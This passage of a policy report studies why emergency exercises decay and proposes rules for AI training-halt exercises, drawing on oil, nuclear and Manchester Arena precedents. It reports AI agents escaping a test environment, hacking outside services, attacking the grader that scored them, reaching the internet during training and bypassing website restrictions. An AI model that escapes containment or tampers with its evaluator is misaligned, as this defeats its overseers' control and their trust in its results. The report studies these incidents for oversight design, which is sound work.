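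An emergency is a good reason to skip an exercise only if the response used the procedures the exercise would have tested and somebody reviewed the results. The IEA's 2022 stock releases meet the first condition for an exercise on releasing stocks, but not for one on oil sharing, which members did not use.

The most favorable explanation for smooth exercises is that a mature system has few faults left. The next real emergency can test this. If it also reveals few faults, the system is probably in good shape, but if emergencies keep revealing basic faults after smooth exercises, the exercises are missing them.

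For systems that almost never face an emergency, exercise organisers could plant some harmless faults, such as a wrong telephone number in the exercise directory. Suppose they plant ten, and participants find eight of those and four real faults. This suggests that participants find about 80 percent of faults, so there were about five real ones. If participants find the same four real faults but only two planted ones, the estimate rises to 4 / 0.2 = 20. The exercise report would list four real faults in both cases, but in the second case about 16 more would remain. With only ten planted faults the estimate is rough, and it assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

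### Whether exercises improve real responses

Much of the research measures how participants feel after an exercise. In *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, Peterson and Perry (1999) studied professional firefighters in two exercises, one on hazardous materials and one on mass casualties. Their design was quasi-experimental, without random assignment. They concluded that successful exercises can improve firefighters' views of their teamwork, training, equipment and wider response network. The effect on their confidence in the plans was unclear. As with the Moroccan satisfaction survey, greater confidence is weak evidence that an exercise revealed any faults.

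The bombing of the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people, let researchers study exercises that were followed by a real attack. Two months earlier, the city's health services had held two exercises on a mass casualty incident. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff distributed and treated 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both exercises tested a new plan for sending patients to hospitals according to how many each could take.

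Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own preparation at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. This was the only statistically significant difference among 18 measures of training, performance and resources. The two groups rated their personal performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten people in each group said their main role had been clear.

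Socrates, the operational exercise, seems to have helped more than Elsa, the discussion. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa (eight had attended both). The difference doesn't prove that operational exercises are better, because the numbers are small and Elsa mainly served commanders.

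In interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders, one consultant said that Socrates had given officials enough confidence to use the new distribution plan on the night of the bombing. Hospitals had fixed problems with blood supplies after the exercise. Another interviewee had learned to leave operating theatre space for patients with head injuries and believed that this saved lives.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, because the study relied on volunteers' accounts of their own work. Most of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped run the exercises. The survey could have understated the benefits too. Some people who had missed the exercises said they had relied on colleagues who had attended, which would have made the two groups' performance more alike.

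The police response to the same bombing is a reason not to generalise from the hospitals. Greater Manchester's emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack in May 2016, in Exercise Winchester Accord. The force duty officer, the police inspector in initial command, was overwhelmed early in the exercise, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* reported from the public inquiry that the exercise also revealed major communication problems between the services.

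A year later, on the night of the bombing, the duty officer was struggling with too many roles within 26 minutes of the explosion, and colleagues had difficulty reaching him by phone. He denied being overwhelmed, but the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, found that he had too much to do. Greater Manchester Police admitted in 2022 that it had failed to act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's burden.

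Winchester Accord therefore worked as a test, but the police did not correct the fault it found. The hospitals may have done better because their exercises were more recent and some of their problems were cheap to fix. Relieving a police inspector of several duties probably required more staff and a new command structure. The two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

There is better experimental evidence for debriefings, in which people review what they have just done. Stoto and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which debriefings improved performance by about 25 percent on average compared with a control group. They also describe a study in which Israeli soldiers on a navigation course benefited more from reviewing both successes and failures than from reviewing only failures. But the 46 studies measured individuals and teams, often in simulators or games. Unlike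 a soldier, who can try the route again the next day, a health ministry may wait years for another pandemic. Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on whether such reviews improve public health emergency preparedness.

Recent reviews of exercises are favourable but cautious. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) covered 29 papers and called exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning, but asked for more rigorous evaluation. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies on how to improve public health exercises. Ten of these evaluated a single exercise, and many relied on the reflections of the people who had designed it. Only six of the studies reported enough to meet more than half the items on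 a standard quality checklist.

Chambers and colleagues say that research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies is underdeveloped. Most of the articles they reviewed described exercises with more than one aim, such as training staff and assessing their performance. They advise choosing one main aim early and designing everything around it, because several aims can conflict. They also cite a review of 31 tabletop exercises that recommended building new exercises around problems found in earlier ones, instead of starting with a hazard. This would make it easier to check whether those problems had been fixed.

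### Why the same lessons return

Organisations seem to keep relearning the same lessons partly because of how researchers sort them. Donahue and Tuohy read reports on major disasters from the previous two decades, excluding exercises, and then asked eleven managers which problems kept returning. The managers named command, communications, planning, resources and public relations. Almost any large disaster will cause trouble in each of these areas, and two failures listed under "communications" may be otherwise unrelated. Donahue and Tuohy also acknowledged that responders notice these problems because they put so much effort into these tasks.

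After-action reports make it hard to track whether the same lessons recur. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (2012) examined 91 American reports and found no consistency in how they named or defined the capabilities they assessed. More than 90 percent of the hurricane reports had no observations about public warnings and information. A researcher counting repeated lessons could easily mistake that absence for a sign that warnings had improved.

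The overloaded duty officer in Manchester is stronger evidence, because the same post failed in the same way in an exercise and then in an attack. Donahue and Tuohy's managers offered a plausible explanation for failures like this. Writing a report makes an agency feel it has learned, but nobody turns the lesson into regular training. Staff who do practise a new procedure often practise it too little to trust it, and they return to the old one under stress. Agencies then judge the change by "simply noticing improvement, rather than actively testing for it", so the next emergency takes them by surprise.

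Some agencies in Manchester had no system for ensuring that staff learned from exercises, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International. Senior commanders also did little checking. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) reported that almost all of those who testified thought it was not their job to check that their subordinates had done what they should. Sir John Saunders, the inquiry's chair, considered this understandable, since checking takes time and can look like distrust, but he concluded that checking would have allowed serious omissions to be corrected quickly.

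Saunders selected some of his recommendations for monitoring over a set period instead of leaving all the follow-up to the emergency services. He chose areas in which substantial progress was possible in that time. Monitoring keeps up the pressure after a report has left the news, but a high completion rate for these recommendations would be weak evidence about reforms that take longer.

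## Where AI halt exercises would be most exposed to decay

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement lets anyone order an AI halt, so there is no standby regime to exercise yet. Governments have agreed on a few things that a halt would need, such as a way for the United States and China to warn each other. Two AI companies also stopped or delayed some of their own training in 2026, so exercise designers have real events to learn from.

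### What governments and companies have agreed or proposed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The channel resembles the notification half of the nuclear conventions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The next talks were due in November, and it is unclear whether they took place.

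At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

The British government hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the aim of a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Two cover disclosing risks and letting independent experts check how developers manage them, and a third covers keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. The guardrail closest to a halt says that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it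 is going wrong and step in. The announcement does not describe a procedure for stepping in across borders.

On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insists that companies must keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The proposal implies a kind of conditional halt, since a developer that reached a limit without the safeguards would have to wait.

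Many people who build AI want governments to help slow its development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 leaders and researchers at AI companies signed a statement urging Washington to back international work to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

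The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants an actual pause in AI research and development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that it should begin as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and he points to two published proposals for one, Plan A and Plan S. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

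It is unclear whether any government, company or research group has rehearsed a coordinated stop to training. The best available evidence comes from companies that actually stopped some of their work.

### Two companies that paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

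OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

Anthropic's pause was calmer, and no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei announcing that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

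| | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Models had hacked outside systems, and an upcoming model showed dangerous hacking skills | The company wanted better security and alignment |
| Main training affected | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Other research and development |
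| Who decided | The company | The company |

Anthropic's delay was a unilateral pause rather than an exercise, and it had real downsides. It shows that a leading company can postpone an important training run without a legal order and without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

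Anthropic's postponement of a run provides much less evidence about a coordinated halt. Anthropic chose the date, length and terms itself, so nobody tested whether it would obey an outside order at short notice. The run had not begun, and postponing it was presumably easier than interrupting one halfway through. No other company had to reciprocate, and Anthropic did not have to verify that a competitor had stopped.

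The delay may also have done little to reduce the danger it was meant to address. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On these figures, Anthropic gained one day for every 14 to 21 days of its six-week pretraining delay, probably because research continued in the meantime. The estimate is for one company's delay, so it can't be used to work out how much time a halt by all the leading developers would gain.

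Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. The same forecasters estimate that if this rule applied throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. An exercise that scored companies by how long they paused training would rank the six-week pretraining delay far above the 14-day wait, even though the wait appears to delay full automation longer. Lifland also values the wait as practice in slowing down this way, which makes it closer to a rehearsal than the pretraining delay is.

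OpenAI's pause is the better model for an emergency scenario because it began with an incident and interrupted work that was under way. With the pause, OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools, which is the kind of gap a good exercise should reveal, and it extended the coverage. However, the pause was one company's decision about its own computers.

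Predictions about how AI halt exercises would decay have to be based on these pauses and the older programmes. The four signs of decay would probably appear in AI as follows.

### Who would come to the exercise

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, the most serious automated alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. These teams would have to carry out much of a halt, so an exercise without them would be a token one even if every company attended.

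Companies may well send policy staff instead of engineers. Policy staff already deal with governments, and a company in a race can't easily spare an engineer for two days. Policy staff, lawyers and executives belong in some parts of an exercise, for instance when a company must decide whether it can legally obey a request from abroad. But it becomes a problem if a policy director says the company would stop its training run and the organisers record the run as stopped.

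Companies could also gain from attending an exercise regardless of the results. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. He considers this a strong force for safety, and it may be. But recruits can see whether a company takes part in halt exercises far more easily than they can judge whether the exercises are any good. Meyer and Rowan's theory would therefore predict that exercises are well attended but easy.

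AI halt exercises might leave out some of the developers that matter most. An exercise limited to the six companies in the White House accord would not include everyone able to train powerful models, and Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. In the fifth oil test, the United States similarly kept its smaller oil companies as observers. Such an omission would be harder to justify for an AI halt, because a single developer that kept training could overtake those that had stopped.

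Some of the people who build the models support slowing down, which is a reason to expect better. The 1,300 signatories of the July statement included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. If technical leaders like these wanted to know whether a halt would work, their companies might send people to the exercises who have the authority to stop a run.

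### Questions that a scenario could leave out

The easiest AI halt exercise would begin after someone had declared the halt and everyone had accepted it. The early oil tests began in much the same way, and WHO's second Polaris exercise began after the declaration of an emergency. Organisers of an AI exercise would have a stronger excuse for skipping the declaration, since no rule yet determines who may declare a halt, but skipping it would hide how serious that gap is.

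**Who declares a halt** is already disputed within one country. Amodei's legislative proposals would let the government block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk, under a process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. Two governments assessing the same alert would probably disagree even more, especially if the evidence came from a company in only one of the countries. Participants might find this argument very uncomfortable to rehearse, since it would show how much evidence each government demands before it acts.

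**Which training runs count** could decide whether a halt achieves anything. An agreement covering only pretraining would have let OpenAI continue the reinforcement learning it paused in August, while one covering only reinforcement learning would not have required Anthropic's delay. Both companies also continued other research. An exercise could leave this question untested by giving each company a single training run clearly labelled as forbidden.

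Exemptions for safety work would be harder still. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved paused workloads to more secure systems. This makes sense, because researchers need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. But in a halt, a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A halt that covered all use of the most capable models might therefore switch off some defences, but exempting those defences would leave the systems people were worried about running. In the July incident, according to Amodei, the agents also attacked the "grader", the system that evaluated their performance. An exercise in which every monitoring tool reported accurately would not prepare anyone for a similar attack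 during a halt.

**Who pays** would probably not come up in a short exercise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for an hour costs

100,000 × $2 = $200,000,

which a large company could write off as the price of a drill. A two-week halt lasts 336 hours and would cost $67.2 million in rent alone. The company might worry even more about losing its lead. OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of its new security measures, and those were its own choice. Like the oil companies of the 1970s, AI companies could reasonably demand that their competitors make a comparable sacrifice. An hour-long drill could prove that engineers know how to stop a cluster, but not that their employer would keep it idle for a month.

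**What happens if one party refuses** may be the most awkward of these questions. To rehearse a refusal realistically, China or the United States would have to play a government that breaks an agreement, or reveal what it would do if the other side broke it. Lifland has published a fallback of this kind, but a government may not want its rival to know how long it would wait before resuming training. Diplomats who had spent months arranging an exercise would have good reasons to leave refusal out. The exercise would then resemble a ConvEx-3, in which every government has agreed to cooperate.

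Participants and organisers may also have a stake in the result. A company whose leader calls a pause infeasible would find a smooth exercise awkward, as would organisers who campaign for a halt if the exercise failed. Oil-sharing tests had the same problem because American policy was to rely on the market. An exercise's conclusions will deserve less trust if either group writes the scenario alone.

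### Reasons to keep the results private

Companies would have unusually good reasons for secrecy. A full report might reveal how to reach a company's model weights, how its monitoring works or how far its next model has progressed. Governments might classify the findings because they consider advanced AI important to national security. Amodei also notes that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support. A company's lawyers might therefore restrict what it tells competitors during an exercise, even if it had no faults to hide.

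Publishing only totals, as the IAEA did for its contact points, would offer little anonymity with so few participants. The channel between the United States and China connects only two governments, so if a drill produced one late reply, each would know whose it was, and the public would soon guess. An exercise for the handful of leading AI companies would have almost the same problem.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is more encouraging than this suggests. Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI published an account of its pause that described the gap in its monitoring, and it promised a technical report. By comparison, the British government took four years to publish the Cygnus report. But OpenAI's account was the company's own version, and Fortune reported that four of the five hacked services remained unnamed.

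Embedded evaluators could provide a more independent record. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees and to report incidents. They could observe a halt exercise from inside a company, much as GAO's staff observed the oil tests. But GAO published its findings, and it is unclear how much the evaluators could publish.

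Whether a company discloses a failure may depend on what went wrong. It might gladly publish a fault it had already fixed, especially if doing so made it look responsible, but keep quiet about evidence that it would not obey a halt. If companies published only the fixed faults, the public record would look candid but omit the finding that other governments most needed.

### Faults that change faster than the exercise cycle

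The IEA schedules its exercises every two years, and recent ConvEx-3 exercises took place every four. Either interval would be very long for AI. If a leading company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, even the shorter interval is eight times as long as its lead.

Amodei's forecast shows how quickly a scenario could become obsolete. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. An exercise held that month and repeated every two years would next take place in September 2028, at least a year after the period he was worried about. On a four-year cycle, it would next take place in 2030. He may be wrong about the date, but if an exercise programme could not respond to such a forecast, its participants would be preparing for the previous generation of AI.

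Technical recommendations would age just as quickly. In the weeks after the July incident, OpenAI changed how it isolated its workloads, connected them to the internet and monitored them. On 7 August, it decided that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking skills and added another monitoring requirement. A report on an exercise held in June would have described arrangements that were out of date by the end of August. Even the British inquiry's three-month deadline for exercise reports would have been too long for technical faults.

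Rapid change could also make it harder to tell whether anyone had fixed a fault. Suppose an exercise finds that engineers cannot stop one cluster without losing weeks of work. A year later the company has replaced the cluster, and officials close the recommendation. Nobody has corrected the design or procedure that caused the fault, so the new cluster may have it too. A company could also fix a fault properly and then reintroduce it while moving to new equipment, and officials who only counted closed recommendations would miss the fault in either case.

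Confusion about who has authority and what has been agreed should last longer. Better chips won't help if nobody knows which official can ask China to stop a training run, or if two companies read an exemption differently. An exercise held every two years could still find such problems and give governments time to correct them, although staff turnover would gradually undo some of the training.

The speed of AI development also has an advantage. OpenAI defined new security requirements and began to apply them within weeks, whereas the NRC's reform of nuclear exercises took years. A company that owns its computers and fears another incident can correct some faults almost at once. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, so companies may often be able to check whether their corrections worked, as Nigerian officials do with Lassa fever. Governments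 would have fewer chances to test an international halt, because companies can handle most incidents without asking another country to stop anything.

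## Rules that would help an AI halt exercise programme resist decay

A real incident tested OpenAI's new monitoring about a month after the company announced it, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from the company's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside service, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

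The alert is some evidence that OpenAI had corrected the monitoring gap it found in July. But the automatic stop also had a fault, and an exercise that timed only the alert and the acknowledgement would still have produced a good result. The seven rules in the table are meant to help a programme keep finding faults like this one after its first few years. Some of the precedents are failures that the corresponding rule would have prevented.

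| Rule | Sign of decay it counters | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required roles, filled by people with real authority | Token participation | Ministers in Exercise Cygnus | Senior people's time |
| Independent scenario writers and decisions they may not omit | Awkward questions avoided | The American rule on varied scenarios | A permanent staff |
| Unannounced communication drills | Token participation | "Ping" tests of contact points | Disturbed nights |
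| Separate test and training sessions | Awkward questions avoided | Coached drills at American nuclear plants | Two sessions instead of one |
| A public summary with a restricted annex | Results kept private | FEMA's public findings | Embarrassment |
| A recommendations register with verified closure | Recommendations not carried out | Repeat exercises ordered by FEMA | Retesting |
| A fixed schedule with automatic notice of lapses | Falling participation | The IEA's gap from 2018 to 2024 | Exercises at inconvenient times |

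### People who could stop a real run

For each exercise, organisers would list the roles that a real halt needs and fill each one only with someone who holds its powers in their ordinary job. At an AI company, these roles include the engineer who can end a training run and the executive who can overrule that engineer. If no such person fills a role, organisers would report that part of the halt as untested, however well everyone else performed.

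*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large AI project, recommends appointing one person to carry out a pause whenever a member of the technical staff requests it. It also proposes that any worried employee be able to trigger an initial halt. Naming one person makes it easy to know whom to invite to an exercise. But the pause then depends on that person being available, so in some exercises the organisers should announce that this person is on a plane.

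Cloud companies belong on the list too. Large models run across many data centres, and Stan notes that a developer may not control all of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that companies renting out chips can cut off a model's access to that hardware, which makes these companies useful in a halt if the developer cannot or will not act.

Deciding whom a government should send is harder. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous system. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let state officials do something similar, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Until such a law passes,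 an exercise may have to leave the role empty and report that it did so.

The strongest objection to this rule is that people with this much authority will not come, or will come only once. Organisers can ask less of them than of the engineers. Ministers chaired only two meetings in Cygnus, but their presence still exposed a serious problem. A deputy should also count if they would be on duty in a real emergency.

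### Scenarios that participants do not control

A small independent office would write the scenarios. Members would fund it for several years at a time, so that they could not cut its budget after one embarrassing exercise. They could correct technical mistakes in the scenarios but not veto a subject. Outsiders may not know the systems well enough to check alone that the invented events make sense, so a few company engineers could help and then sit out the exercise.

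The office would also publish a list of decisions that it may not leave out for long:

- who declares the halt, and on what evidence
- which training runs must stop
- which safety work may continue
- what the others do if one party refuses
- who decides that training may resume

American bills show why the second item needs rehearsing. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, notes that California's failed bill SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" to include stopping a model's training. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists stopping a model from producing answers, ending users' access and shutting the technology down, but it does not name training. As drafted, it also covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company's lawyers could argue that an order under the Act did not cover an unfinished model that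 no customer had used, and it would be better to hear that argument in an exercise than during an emergency.

The last item is easy to forget because an exercise usually ends once everyone has stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that technical teams present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, before training resumes. After the September incident, OpenAI planned to resume once it had validated its own fixes and done more adversarial testing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In an international halt, other parties would want to see the evidence, and they might disagree about whether it was sufficient.

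As under the American nuclear rule, participants could work out which items on a fixed list were still to come. Drawing the decisions by lot would prevent this, but at some cost to coverage. If each exercise includes two of the five decisions, drawn afresh, the chance that a particular one never comes up in four exercises is

(3/5)⁴ ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent. The office could instead include the decision it has neglected longest and draw the other by lot. Participants could then prepare for one of the two.

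Governments would object most to rehearsing a refusal to halt, since it might reveal what they would do in a real case. Retired diplomats could instead play an invented state that breaks the agreement. The exercise would be less realistic, because nobody would learn how China or the United States would behave, but the other participants would still have to decide how long to keep their own companies idle. Some governments may still stay away, and independent scenario writers cannot make them attend.

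### Messages without warning

Members would agree once that a test message may arrive at any time, and the organisers would then send messages without further notice. UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that some international secretariats already run "ping" tests that time how quickly contact points reply. The UN has since set up a directory of contact points for cyber incidents. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reported that 92 states had named theirs by 9 May 2024 and that the first ping was planned for 10 June. Announcing the first test is reasonable because it mainly finds wrong addresses, but later tests need to arrive unexpectedly.

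They also need to be numerous. Suppose that a regime has 20 parties, its target is for 95 percent of calls to get an answer in time, and contact points really manage 80 percent. With one call to each party, the regime meets its target if at least 19 answer. The chance of this is

20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percent. In roughly one round out of 14, a regime that misses a fifth of its calls would appear to meet the standard. With 100 independent calls, at least 95 must get an answer, and the chance of that falls to about 0.002 percent.

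The second figure depends heavily on the calls being independent. The organisers would probably get to 100 by calling each of the 20 parties five times, and an office whose night officer has left without being replaced will fail all five calls that month. In the extreme case, each office has an 80 percent chance of being reachable for the whole month, and all its calls turn out the same way. The 100 calls then provide no more information than 20, and the chance of a misleading pass goes back up to 7 percent.

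Real offices would fall in between. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls to each party and ρ measures how alike the results of those calls are, from 0 to 1. With five calls to each party and ρ at 0.5, 100 calls give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the chance of a misleading pass is roughly 0.6 percent. Spreading the calls over several months and different hours would make them more independent.

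Organisers should also publish how many parties failed repeatedly, because the overall rate doesn't show this. An 80 percent answer rate could mean that every office misses an occasional call or that a fifth of the offices never answer, and these problems need different fixes. But five calls are too few to show that a particular office is reliable, since an office that answers 80 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of answering all five.

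These drills cost little. The serious objection to them is that a rival government could mistake a midnight test message about an AI incident for a real one. Each test message should therefore carry an agreed label that marks it as a test. The label makes the drill easier, because the duty officer knows that nothing is at stake, but a false alarm between the United States and China would be much worse than response times that look slightly better than they would in a real incident.

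### Keeping tests apart from training

The programme would keep training sessions separate from tests. Participants in a training session may know the scenario and get help from instructors, and nobody keeps score. In a test, the organisers give no help and the results count. American nuclear plants already do something like this by holding coached drills between their graded exercises. The AI halt programme would also forbid anyone from citing a training session as evidence that the system works. The IEA's committee of member governments cited training in this way after the fifth oil test.

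*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular tabletop simulations for AI companies, chip providers and government agencies, so that staff remember emergency procedures and the lessons of past close calls. These simulations would be useful training, but they could not show that a halt would work.

Small teams may reasonably complain that they cannot spare people for both training and tests. People also learn from tests, sometimes more than from lessons. If a company can run only one session, the organisers should decide beforehand whether it is training or a test, and should not relabel a test as training because it went badly.

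### A public summary and a restricted annex

The public summary would list the participants' roles, the decisions in the scenario, the time each step took, the number of serious faults that appeared and the number of faults left over from earlier exercises. The restricted annex would hold phone numbers, security details and anything else that might help someone steal a model. This division would keep most of the candour that confidentiality encourages, while letting the programme name poor performers, as FEMA does.

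OpenAI published its account of the September incident within a week, including the failure of the automatic stop. A company can evidently release unflattering results quickly, so a 30-day deadline for the public summary looks realistic. Disclosure took longer in another case, when one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June and, according to TechSpot, the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI may have discovered the incident late, but a deadline counted from discovery would at least make any delay in reporting easy to measure.

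National law could hinder publication. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from freedom of information laws. It would also require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, but would exclude incidents that happen during structured testing. The government might then never learn of a fault that appeared in a drill. Exercise rules should require the report anyway, and the organisers should write the public summary as a separate document so that nobody has to extract it from secret material.

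The restricted annex could be used to hide awkward findings. To prevent this, an auditor who has read both the annex and the public summary could state publicly whether the summary omits any serious fault. Restrictions on the annex could also expire after two years unless someone renews them and gives a reason.

### Counting only what passes a second test

Each recommendation would go into a register with an owner and a deadline. The owner could report it complete, but it would be marked closed only after a retest.

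Suppose a register contains 40 recommendations, and their owners have reported 30 complete. If organisers have retested 12 of those 30 and nine passed, only nine are confirmed complete.

| | Number | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported complete | 30 | 75% |
| Retested | 12 | 30% |
| Passed the retest | 9 | 22.5% |

A press officer would quote the 75 percent figure, but evidence supports only 22.5 percent. The difference consists of three recommendations that failed their retest and 18 that nobody has retested. The three that failed should go back on the list of open faults, but the 18 should be handled differently because they may be good repairs.

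The verified rate is therefore only a minimum for the share of faults that are gone. If an auditor chose the 12 recommendations at random, the nine passes suggest that 22 or 23 of the 30 would pass, which is about 56 percent of the whole register, though 12 retests give only a rough estimate. If the owners chose them, the estimate is probably also too high, because they would tend to pick the ones they expected to pass.

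A pass should also expire, perhaps after a year or when a company replaces the equipment. Otherwise the register would fill up with passes for clusters that nobody uses any more.

Retesting takes time that organisers could spend looking for new faults, and they cannot retest some recommendations on demand, such as those for a new law. The register could list these separately, with a reason for each. If that list grew quickly, an auditor should ask why.

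### Dates that nobody can quietly miss

The programme would publish its dates several years ahead. If an exercise did not take place, a notice would appear on its website the next day, without needing anyone's approval. The IEA postponed its 2020 exercise for a good reason, but nobody had to explain publicly why there was none in 2023 either. The British board responsible for the Cygnus lessons went a year without meeting, so missed meetings about unfinished recommendations should trigger the same notice.

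AI develops too fast for a two-year interval between exercises. Communication drills could be held monthly and larger tests every six months, with technical scenarios written late enough to reflect current models. A real halt could replace a test if it used the same procedures and the parties published a review.

A fixed schedule can itself turn exercises into a routine, since people may hold them only because they are due. It could also pull engineers away from a real incident. Allowing one postponement of up to 60 days, with a published reason, would free engineers to handle the incident but wouldn't keep the exercises from becoming routine.

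### Should a drill stop a real training run?

The case for real stops rests largely on an OpenAI run in September, when the automatic stop did not work and staff ended the run by hand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems relatively straightforward technically, provided that they are confined to data centres. This may well be right about the engineering, as the manual shutdown suggests. But participants in a tabletop exercise would have assumed that the automatic stop worked.

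| Question | Discussion | Stop on a small replica | Brief stop of a real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop, and what is exempt? | Yes | No | Partly |
| Does the stop command work? | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Does the automatic stop work on this particular run? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the run resume undamaged? | No | Mostly | Yes |
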